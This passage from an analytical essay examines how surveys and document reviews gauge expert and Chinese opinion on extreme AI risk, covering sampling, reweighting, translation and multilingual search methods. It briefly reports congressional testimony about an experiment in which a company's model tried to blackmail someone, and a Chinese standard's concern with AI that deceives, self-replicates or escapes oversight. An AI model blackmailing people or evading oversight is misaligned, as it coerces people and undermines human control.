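O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, and gives people who would frame the risks differently no way to say so. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

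The first part of this criticism has some merit. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that small changes in wording alter the answers. They cite an extreme case in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made the same mistake, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It argues that the question is worth asking because people used to say nobody working in AI was worried, and even rough answers show that this is false.

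The complaint about diversity is weaker, because Grace and colleagues show the spread of individual answers and let respondents add their own concerns to the 11 listed. In their survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

AI Impacts says UCL's method looks worse in most relevant ways. It cites the 4% response rate, no reported attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, an unclear choice of whom to invite, and the exclusion of a fifth of completed surveys. The first two points are fair, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. The other two concern an earlier report on the survey. The 2026 paper describes the sampling frame in detail and says the team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

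Either survey could still have attracted unusual people. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave extinction a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced that figure. This is good evidence, although the paper is inconsistent about how much respondents who had thought more about the subject differed. In one table, 71% of them give extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%, but in another, apparently the same group has a median of 5%.

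Non-response and self-selection can affect survey results much more than leaving out a language. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the range of 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and answer format and to AI progress since 2023.

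### Respondents who studied in Asia

Grace and colleagues compared people by where they earned their first degree. The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% for those who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe. The Asian group also expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years earlier. People from Asia responded less often than average, so AI Impacts concludes that a representative survey would produce earlier forecasts for advanced AI and higher estimates of its danger.

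The difference between regions is less reliable than it looks, though that inference is reasonable. On the general question about long-run effects, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region. Respondents from Asia were also more hopeful, giving extremely good outcomes a median chance of 15%, compared with 10% for the others. The five-point gap on extinction is no larger than the one a change of wording produced. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers.

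The comparison also does not isolate the effect of language. "Asia" combines China with Japan, South Korea and India, where many universities teach in English, and all these respondents had published at English-language venues. The result is some evidence about researchers who began their education in Asia and joined the international field, but it is a poor guide to people who write about AI only in Chinese.

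### What reweighting can correct

When a group answers less often than others, an analyst can give each of its answers more weight. To find out which groups answered less often in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not responded. They found that people in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, women about 66%, and researchers in industry about 61%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* applies the 84% figure to people who had studied in Asia, which is a different group because some of them may work elsewhere.

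Suppose people from Asia make up 35% of respondents. Since they respond at 0.84 times the average rate, their share of those invited must have been larger:

share of those invited = 35% ÷ 0.84 ≈ 42%

To restore the balance, the analyst counts each answer from Asia as 1.2 answers (42 ÷ 35) and each answer from elsewhere as about 0.9 (58 ÷ 65). The table shows the effect, using invented figures for the share of people who are concerned.

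| Concerned in Asia | Concerned elsewhere | Total before reweighting | Total after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| 60% | 10% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 35.0% | 42.0% |

Reweighting moves the total by 7% of the gap between the two groups. If the gap is ten points, as in the first row, the correction is less than one point. Even if everyone in Asia were concerned and nobody else was, the correction would be only seven points. In the real survey, 624 of the 1,609 people in one regional comparison (39%) had studied in Asia, which would lead to much the same result. Reweighting might not move the median at all, because the overall median has to lie between the two groups' medians of 5% and 10%, and so many answers are exactly 5% that it could easily stay there.

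Of the 3,765 respondents to UCL's survey who named the country where they worked, 25% were in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. China's small share is surprising, given that institutions there produce over a third of the AI publications in one large index. Researchers may have been more willing to answer a university they knew, or less willing to answer in English. The UCL team does not report where the people it invited worked, so outsiders cannot calculate a relative response rate like the one AI Impacts calculated, which makes the responses harder to reweight.

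Readers can still estimate how much the small share of respondents in China might matter. Suppose 10% of UCL's respondents in China named existential risk. Then about 2.8% of the others did. If people in China should have made up 30% of the sample instead of 8%, the total would rise from 3.4% to about 5%. Existential risk would move up the list of worries, but about 95% of researchers would still have named something else.

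All these corrections assume that people who did not answer think like people from the same region who did. An analyst cannot check this assumption by reweighting. If researchers in China who worry about extinction are more willing than their colleagues to answer foreign surveys, giving more weight to answers from China makes the error worse.

### Researchers outside the sampling frame

Reweighting only changes how much each answer counts, so it cannot represent researchers who had no chance of an invitation. If an analyst gives Chinese respondents more weight, Chinese authors at NeurIPS stand in for people who publish in Chinese journals. The error formula for literature reviews applies here too, with u as the share of researchers outside the survey's frame, but no survey has measured how their views differ from those of researchers inside it.

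How much this matters depends on what the results are supposed to show. The loss is probably small for leading machine-learning researchers, because many of those in China appear at these conferences. Both frames would miss most of the Chinese philosophers and historians who have written at length about extreme risk, but they would also miss most of their English-speaking counterparts. The AI Impacts frame also leaves out engineers who don't publish, whatever language they speak. Language is therefore one of several reasons why "AI researchers" in a headline refers to a narrower group than a reader might think.

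Treating these surveys as a measure of Chinese expert opinion is a more serious mistake, because they miss researchers who publish only in Chinese. To reach those researchers, a team would need a second list of names drawn from Chinese publications.

### Surveys in Chinese

Surveys conducted in Chinese have mostly asked students and the public. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report the answers of 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University in April 2024. They recruited them on "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform that each university restricts to current students, and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan, or up to about $2.80. They modelled several questions on American polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, which makes a rough comparison possible:

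| | Students in Beijing, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems | 35% | 51% (Rethink Priorities), 58–61% (YouGov) |
| Think AI could threaten humanity's existence | 17% | 44% think extinction somewhat or very likely (YouGov) |
| Think AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% think it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
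| Want the government to regulate AI | 85% | 70% (Rethink Priorities) |

The students were much less worried than the American public. Four in five agreed that AI will do more good than harm. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans, though more worried, had also put AI last in a very similar question.

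The students appeared more concerned when asked which risks from AI troubled them most. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27% of first-choice votes, and existential risk came second. As in the two surveys of researchers, how concerned people appear depends heavily on whether they are estimating a danger or ranking it against others, and on which others are listed.

The comparison with Americans has obvious weaknesses. Students at two elite universities are younger and better educated than the general public, and there is no matching survey of students at elite American universities. The American polls were about a year older. The questions were also worded differently. One asked the students how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race. Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement and compare them with answers to an American question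 about likelihood, though a person may consider something likely without worrying about it much.

Readers should also take the figures from the body of the article rather than its summary. The summary says that 31% of students want the government to regulate AI and that 7% think safe development needs cooperation between China and the United States, but the detailed results give 85.3% and 60.7%. The summary apparently omits the digits before the decimal points, so anyone who quoted it would report nearly the opposite of what the students said.

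Corvino and Li also describe two surveys by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi. One asked students and scholars in AI-related fields whether people can and should develop "strong AI" (强人工智能), a term that covered human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 76% thought it could be achieved. According to Corvino and Li, most thought this would not happen before 2050, and around 90% thought it would happen only after 2120. The 90% figure looks doubtful. It would make the 2050 result almost redundant, and the AI Impacts respondents gave much earlier dates, with even odds by 2047 overall and still earlier dates from those who had studied in Asia. Corvino and Li do not report how many respondents thought people should develop strong AI.

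The centre's other survey asked a Chinese sample about pausing "giant AI experiments". It found that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.65% supported a pause in all research on large models. If these were separate answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the Beijing students. But 91% supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Like the students' answers, this fits the view that many people in China seem to want firm rules for AI without a halt to its development.

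Senior Chinese scientists such as Zhang Bo have warned of losing control of AI, and researchers educated in Asia gave extinction a higher probability than others did, but most students in Beijing dismissed the threat. This evidence does not suggest that Chinese researchers and the Chinese public share one view.

### Translation, panels and political caution

A poll in many languages can put the same question to the public in each country. In January 2022, the polling company Ipsos found that 78% of respondents in China thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% in the United States. China's share was the highest of any country surveyed. The poll came out before ChatGPT, when many people had never knowingly used AI, and Ipsos asked about benefits in general. A person who thinks AI products are useful may still think superintelligence would be dangerous, so the 43-point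 gap does not measure a difference in views about extinction.

Translation can alter such results even when the translator makes no mistakes. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which Chinese readers know better. The English term refers to AI that would change society on a very large scale, and may not exist yet. The Chinese term suggests the most advanced systems companies have now. Someone thinking of a chatbot will probably be less worried than someone thinking of a machine that runs the economy, so substitutions like this could explain part of the difference between students in Beijing and Americans. Corvino and Li tried to phrase each question so that people would give the same answer in either language, but do not report testing whether they succeeded.

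A probability is easier to translate than a word like "worried", because 5% means the same in Chinese and English, but the description of the event still has to be translated. "Severe disempowerment" is not an everyday phrase even in English, and a Chinese version could easily sound more like losing political rights than like humanity losing control of its future. AI Impacts tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered. Doing the same with Chinese speakers would show whether they have the intended event in mind.

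Many international polls recruit from *online panels*, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. In countries where internet access and education are uneven, panel members tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. They are also likely to benefit from AI first, so a panel may make a country look more optimistic about AI than it is. The Beijing survey has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many students saw the notice on Treehole and ignored it. Corvino and Li checked that the share of men, about 60%, matched their estimate for the two universities, but this check can't show whether people interested in AI were more likely to take part.

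Finally, people may not say what they think. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive the money. The Chinese government promotes AI, and a student who wanted to stop its development might not have said so in a survey linked to a personal account. Such caution would make the students look less worried than they were, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results. Safety was already a legitimate subject in official documents, and 35% of the students were willing to support a pause. Government regulation was the politically convenient answer, and 85% of the students wanted it, but so did 82% of respondents in one American poll, who faced no such pressure.

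Survey researchers can use a *list experiment* to estimate how much caution affects people's answers. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow down its development of AI". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has said so. Comparing that figure with the answers to a direct question would show how many people were hiding their opinion.

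## How policy reviews read sources in other languages

To judge how seriously China or the United States takes extreme AI risk, analysts compare what officials, advisers and companies have published, because governments rarely answer questionnaires frankly. The analysts must choose the texts, find someone who can read them, and decide what counts as agreement. They usually have no complete list of relevant documents, so they cannot calculate a response rate or reweight the results as a survey team can.

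### Collecting statements of concern

Wasil and Durgin (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They looked for public statements by officials, leading academics and people at AI companies about AGI and its worst dangers. They started with the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, and added keywords from the results, including 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment").

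Taking keywords from Chinese texts is better than translating an English list, because it picks up words that Chinese authors use, but it can still miss a lot. 生存风险 is only one of the Chinese terms for existential risk, and an exact search for it would not match the title of Yao and Zhang's 2024 article, which uses the same term with a suffix (生存性风险). Wasil and Durgin studied mainland China and searched only in the simplified characters used there, so their results don't cover Hong Kong or Taiwan.

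The paper uses existing English translations where there are any, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the rest. The bibliography suggests that Durgin translated only a small part of the material. Of the 12 Chinese excerpts in the paper, four come from an official English text of China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Another four are by individual scientists, and all four are cited to a single website about Chinese perspectives on AI. One more is apparently from the 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun and colleagues, and is cited to an English page. Only the remaining three, all from one TC260 standard, are cited to a Chinese file. Most of the evidence is therefore material that someone had already chosen to put into English, even though a fluent reader did the searching.

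Wasil and Durgin's most important choice was to collect only statements that acknowledge extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. They say they were not trying to describe the debate about how likely the risks are, and that their approach was "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive".

A collection like this can establish that the concern exists in China, because a few genuine statements are enough for that. It can't show how common the concern is. Suppose a search finds five experts who warn of catastrophe. They make up half the field if ten experts of similar standing have written about AGI, but 1% if 500 have. The search would return the same five quotations either way, because it leaves out everyone who disagrees or says nothing about the risk. Wasil and Durgin nevertheless write that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" have expressed concern about existential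 risk. They may be right, but their method can't show whether these scholars are a minority or a majority.

The rule also makes the two countries look alike. Wasil and Durgin conclude that Chinese and American experts seem to share an understanding of some of the dangers. It was fair to apply the same rule to both countries, but two collections of warnings will resemble each other even if warnings are ten times as common in one country as in the other.

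The paper still shows some differences between China and the United States. Two of the seven Chinese excerpts on safety and security are about stopping AI from producing politically forbidden content, and nothing on the American side corresponds to them. Another difference lasted only until February 2025, when a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes was launched. The paper had correctly reported in 2024 that China had announced no plans for a formal institute.

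### Comparing whole documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, were more systematic. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells people at home. That rule would have excluded the Bletchley Declaration, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, which 29 governments signed in English at the first AI Safety Summit.

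The team took its government documents from Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, and from a report on AI safety in China by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Using the report was convenient but probably favoured Chinese documents that deal with safety. The team also included papers from AI companies and two proposals that scholars had drafted for a Chinese AI law.

Researchers then read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. They took the labels from AGORA, a classification by CSET at Georgetown, and added "dangerous capabilities". An editor checked samples of the labelling, but the team did not measure how often two people would label the same passage the same way. For each topic, two authors independently graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

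The result was 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages and 12% of the American ones, while the US executive branch supplied 85% of the American passages, many from President Biden's executive order on AI. The study therefore partly compares Chinese companies with the Biden administration. Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis before President Trump revoked the order. They acknowledge that this affects the American half of the comparison, a problem that more care with the Chinese texts could not have prevented.

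The reviewers say they read the documents in the original languages, and researchers fluent in both did the work. Their bibliography lists English translations for at least three of the Chinese documents. This doesn't mean they relied on the translations, since an English version is more useful to most of their readers.

One of these documents is the TC260 standard that Wasil and Durgin quoted. Siddiqui and colleagues call it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and Wasil and Durgin call it *Basic Security Requirements*. Both translations are acceptable because *anquan*, the word in the Chinese title, can mean either "safety" or "security", but a reader of both papers might easily think China had issued two standards.

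The papers also differ in how much weight they give the standard, which tells companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin treat this as one of the main pieces of evidence that China takes long-term risks seriously. Siddiqui and colleagues report "some evidence" of Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight, but find that Americans discuss these dangers much more. They also report that in 2024 the standard mentioned using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft removed this. An analyst who read only one version could have reached the wrong conclusion about current policy, in either direction.

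### When the documents agree on a word

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap on two risks: that users get too little information about an AI system, and that the system does not work reliably. They graded privacy weak, and the other five risks moderate, including dangerous capabilities, the category closest to catastrophic risk. Several of the moderate grades cover large differences in what the documents mean:

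| Topic | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | How much easier AI makes it to build them, compared with using the internet | Often a type of forbidden content; one set of tests listed hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs) | Something that methods of governance can improve | Mostly a built-in problem of AI systems |
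| Outside audits | Desirable because the auditor is independent | An option for companies that cannot do the checks themselves |
| Registration | For models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |

The first row matters most for catastrophic risk. Both countries test whether a chatbot will give dangerous chemical information. A test for forbidden content checks whether the chatbot produces a banned answer, while a test for dangerous capabilities checks whether the answer would help someone build a weapon they could not have built otherwise. A chatbot could fail the first test by repeating something from a school textbook and still pass the second. An English summary stating that both countries "evaluate models for chemical risks" would be accurate but would leave out the difference between these tests.

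The difference may be shrinking. CAICT, the Chinese institute behind the tests, later renamed the category that includes hazardous chemicals from "content security" to "bottom lines" or "red lines", though the tests themselves may not have changed. Chinese companies also cite American work on dangerous capabilities in their papers.

Guo and Zhang's count of the words near "safety" suggested that the two governments were far apart. Siddiqui and colleagues read the passages instead of counting words, and found more agreement. Their categories also made agreement easier to find, because a broad label such as "evaluations" can cover quite different practices. Like Wasil and Durgin, they can't show how common a concern is, because they based each grade on the passages that discuss a topic, so documents that never mention it hardly affect the result.

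That design is reasonable for their purpose of finding subjects that American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. Two governments can hold talks about preventing the theft of AI models even if most of their documents never mention it. The same grades would be poor evidence that the two countries are equally worried.

### Chinese sources and interviews

Published documents often leave out why a government did something and who argued for it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) tried to answer both questions about the body that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Their Carnegie Endowment report, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, combines dozens of interviews with hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents.

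The China AI Safety and Development Association has a different name in Chinese. 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first. Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while development stays the priority at home. But Chinese officials habitually say "development and safety" in that order, so the order in the Chinese name may not have been a deliberate choice for this body.

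Their appendix reprints, in both languages, part of a document from the launch event in Paris. A comparison of the two versions turns up some small differences:

| English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|
| Countries are willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance" | Countries are willing to cooperate on AI development and safety governance |
| Combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Combat the making and spreading of false information |
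| "Set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Give early warning of such systems |

In the last row, the English wording is a more definite commitment, since someone has to set a threshold. But the warning about catastrophic and existential risks to humanity appears in both versions. The Chinese term for existential risk is 生存性风险, which an exact search for Wasil and Durgin's keyword would have missed.

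A reader of English sources could easily overestimate the new body. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it in an English-language newspaper as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found that it was a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test AI models, although some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English.

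They also describe how the body came about. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups apparently competed to become the national counterpart, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of them. A comparison of official texts would miss most of this history, because the texts record only the outcome.

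Readers cannot check what unnamed interviewees said, and Chinese experts who agree to talk to an American think tank are likely to be those with international connections, who may also be more concerned about AI safety. Singer and colleagues, who know the field well, judge the founders' concern about catastrophic risks to be genuine, but the founders are a small group. They are more doubtful about the government, which they think supported the body mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

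The people who do this work are also a small group. All three Carnegie authors commented on drafts of the study by Siddiqui and colleagues. Stephen Clare and Conor McGlynn, who co-wrote that study, also helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as did Scott Singer of Carnegie and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Knowledge of Chinese sources therefore spreads quickly from one project to the next, but when the projects agree about China, their findings are not fully independent.

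### What the *International AI Safety Report* draws on

Bengio and colleagues report that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The countries include China, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya and Mexico, but not the United States. The panel gives technical feedback on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with it.

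The writing team is much less varied. Of the 33 writers that Bengio and colleagues list besides the chair, only Ng works for a Chinese organisation, and nearly all the others work for European or North American ones. An employer is a poor guide to which languages someone reads, so more of the team may read Chinese than this suggests. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft is a major Chinese AI developer. Siddiqui and colleagues found long discussions of risk in papers by Alibaba and Tencent, and a reviewer from either company could have pointed the writers to them.

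A panel member can correct a sentence about China or recommend an article that the writers missed, but only if the member notices the problem, has time to respond and persuades the writers. A search in Chinese would not depend on any one person's memory.

Translation mostly makes a report available in other languages. For example, the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* offers the executive summary in French and Russian. This helps officials who don't read English use the findings, but it doesn't add any French or Russian research to them.

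The 2026 edition has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (2026). The 87 references numbered 140 to 226 are all in English, including ten about how well AI models handle different languages or parts of the world. Most of the others, such as DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, concern what AI systems can do and how to measure it, a subject on which Chinese laboratories also publish in English. These references are therefore weak evidence about how the report treats sources in other languages. The references on loss of control and on government policy would be a better test, because researchers are more likely to write about those subjects in their own languages.

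Counting the languages in a bibliography can also mislead. Siddiqui and colleagues list their Chinese documents under English titles, so a reader who judged by titles would conclude that they used no Chinese sources. An audit has to check which language version of each document the writers read, and few bibliographies record this.

Reviews of AI ethics guidelines face the same problem on a larger scale, because companies, ministries and professional bodies all over the world have written such guidelines. Jobin and colleagues, whose 2019 review covered 84 of them, accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. A Chinese, Japanese or Spanish guideline could be included only if a version existed in one of those five languages. All five are European, and the team chose them because its members could read them, rather than for where guidelines were likely to be. The review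 states this rule, so readers can see that the word "global" in its title does not cover texts available only in Chinese.

### A suspicion in Congress

On 25 June 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on competition with China in AI. Representative Johnson asked Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied. He feared that Americans would worry too much about everything that might go wrong, and suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks. The next member to speak moved on to chipmaking, according to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

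The remark supported a policy argument that if only Americans worry about the risks, every month they spend worrying gives China a month's advantage. Fox Business went further in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, writing that China "likely has no such fears over safety" and quoting Mahnken's suspicion as support.

As a statement about whether a conversation exists, the suspicion was wrong. Besides the scholars who had been writing about these dangers in Chinese for years, there was an official record, much of which Singer and colleagues had described in a report published nine days before the hearing:

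- In 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI models.
- In July 2024, the party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so this is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe.
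- In April 2025, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Mahnken's remark as an example of what people assume when they do not read Chinese. The language barrier only partly explains the remark, because much of this record was also available in English, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Carnegie report, Fu Ying's article and the paper by Wasil and Durgin. Translation had already made the evidence available, but this did not ensure that a witness or a committee would use it.

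A fairer reading of Mahnken's doubt is that Chinese discussion of AI risk does not restrain what China does. A government can warn foreign audiences of catastrophe while urging its own companies to move faster. The sources that refute the literal claim give this version some support. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth, and that the new safety body had not yet led to substantial domestic rules, particularly on rigorous testing of the most advanced models. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed safety commitments, but their signatures do not show that they kept them.

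Another witness at the hearing, Jack Clark of Anthropic, testified that models from companies such as DeepSeek had the same dangerous abilities as American ones but lacked the protections that Anthropic and others add. He said the main interventions he saw made the models conform to party doctrine. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, so Clark had an interest in the comparison. But outsiders can test a released model, so claims like his are easier to check than claims about what Chinese officials privately believe.

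If a conversation counts only when it slows development, it is not clear that Americans were having one either. Clark told the committee that powerful AI might arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, described an experiment in which his company's model tried to blackmail someone, and said that America could win the race.

The two readings of Mahnken's remark lead to different policies. Talking to Beijing about the risks would have little point if nobody in China discussed them, but it could be useful if people there discuss them and the government does not act, provided each side can check what the other does. A third witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, proposed something close to such talks. He wanted the United States to compete hard with China but to consider a narrow dialogue if very powerful and uncontrollable AI seemed imminent. He thought limits on superintelligence might be open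 to discussion if the two countries could verify them.

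## Methods for including other languages

A few translated documents were enough to refute the claim that China had no debate about AI risk. Learning how common a view is among people who write in Chinese requires searching in Chinese and reading a fair sample of the results. Few reviewers plan to search in other languages, even when they accept work written in them. *Language inclusion intentions in scoping reviews* (Wang and Moody, 2025) examined 249 plans for scoping reviews, which map the research on a subject. Of these plans, 121 accepted work in at least one language besides English, but only 13 of those 121 mentioned search terms in another language. Among papers in other languages, the remaining 108 teams would mostly find those with an English title or abstract.

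### Queries and databases

A native speaker who knows the subject should write the search query, taking terms from relevant texts in that language, because translated English terms often don't match. *AI literature review systems* (Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues) gives an example from research on digital reading. English-speaking scholars use "remediation" for the way a new medium reshapes an old one. Spanish-speaking scholars study the same process, but do not use *remediación* or cite the works that coined the English term. To test a query, the team can set aside ten relevant articles before writing it, then check how many of them it finds.

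Searching in other languages can add a lot of material. For *Methods for conducting systematic reviews of risk factors*, graduate students fluent in the languages ran the non-English searches, which supplied 17,290 of the 79,786 titles, or 22%.

The team also needs databases that hold the right journals:

| Language | Database | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure) | Journals, theses and conference papers, mostly by subscription |
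| Spanish and Portuguese | SciELO, Redalyc | Free journals, mainly from Latin America |
| Spanish and Portuguese | Dialnet | A Spanish university's catalogue, strong in law, humanities and social science |
| Japanese | J-STAGE | A government agency's platform for Japanese journals |
| Russian | CyberLeninka | A free library of Russian journals |

Large international indexes are a poor substitute for regional databases. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (2025) warns that OpenAlex often labels non-English texts as English, and that many publications outside the mainstream lack the digital identifier that helps an index find them. But none of the regional databases covers the speeches and essays on local platforms that supplied much of Karson Elmgren's evidence about Chinese scientists.

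Searching Spanish-language journals takes a lot of work, though some of the papers are also available in English. Amano's conservation team screened 26,819 papers in 56 of these journals and found 111 relevant ones. Berdejo-Espinola, Hajas and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish-language text classification for environmental evidence synthesis using multilingual pre-trained models*, tried to use these papers to train screening software and found that at least 42 of the 111 had no abstract, which would cause trouble for a reviewer who screens by abstract. However, of the 10,340 papers they collected from 14 journals, most of them in SciELO, 3,033 also had their main text in English.

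### Access to CNKI

The database CNKI covers more than 90% of China's academic journals, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why*. In April 2023 it stopped foreign subscribers from downloading theses, conference papers, patents and statistics, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* attributed the suspension to China's rules on sending data abroad. China's internet regulator had also been investigating CNKI over "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies, and some other Chinese platforms had cut off foreign users, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing*.

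Most access to CNKI returned in March and April 2024. CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice for the University of California's libraries, lists theses, census data and statistical yearbooks as restored. The *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) from East View, CNKI's distributor, still showed patents and a database of scholarly citations as suspended when it was updated in April 2024. Patents hardly matter for a review of AI risk, but losing the citation database makes it harder to follow references between Chinese articles.

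CNKI's main journal database stayed open throughout, but CNKI had removed some articles while it checked their copyright. CDL warned that these articles did not appear in searches, so a reviewer would not know that anything was missing. These notices seem to be the latest public account of foreign access, so a team should ask its own library what it can reach and record the date of the search.

### Screening and coding

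People who read the language should also decide which articles to keep. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, a plan for a review of programmes against extremism, assigns one reader of the language to remove clearly irrelevant titles. That reader and a second one then screen the abstracts, and later the full texts. The first reader translates the remaining studies into English, and an English-speaking reviewer checks that they meet the same criteria as the other studies.

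Reviewers make more mistakes when they screen articles in languages they cannot read. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a test in which English-speaking reviewers used a ten-question guide to judge 53 articles in 11 other languages. They wrongly excluded six: two in German and one each in French, Turkish, Chinese and Korean.

Language models can reduce the number of abstracts people have to read, but their published error rates are high. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025) reports that most models in earlier tests found over 80% of the relevant abstracts but correctly rejected only around 30% of the irrelevant ones. Such a model would leave people about 700 of every 1,000 irrelevant abstracts to read. Those tests used models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old,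 so current models probably do better.

To code the articles, two people should read each one in its original language and label its claims independently. The team can then report how often the two readers agreed, which Siddiqui and colleagues did not do for their Chinese and American documents. A third coder can label English translations of some of the same articles. If the third coder disagrees with the two readers more often than they disagree with each other, the translations are probably changing the results.

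### How well machine translation works

Reviewers in medicine already rely on machine translation for part of this work, and mostly report few problems:

- For *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, the Cochrane review in which half the studies were Chinese, the team used Google Translate on sections of some Chinese papers. A Chinese speaker checked a random 10% of the information taken from them and found no serious errors.
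- For *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, a 2026 review, two of Anthropic's Claude models separately translated five papers. The reviewers found no differences that would affect the data.
- For *Implementation strategies for evidence-based management of type 2 diabetes*, also from 2026, the team used machine translation on four papers and kept one. A native Spanish speaker confirmed that translation.

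The second of these checks is the weakest, because two models from the same company may make the same mistake. Balk, Chung and colleagues used a stricter design in *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (2013). Fluent speakers extracted data from 50 original articles in five languages, other researchers extracted the same data from Google's translations, and the team compared the two. Machine translation has since improved so much that the results are out of date, but the design would still work well.

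Extracting information from a paper is harder for a model than translating it. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, reports that a single model is about 80% accurate, with 82% in clinical studies and 72% in social science. When two models from different companies gave the same answer, accuracy rose to 94%, and the rate of invented information fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The review also reports that performance drops markedly for non-English texts.

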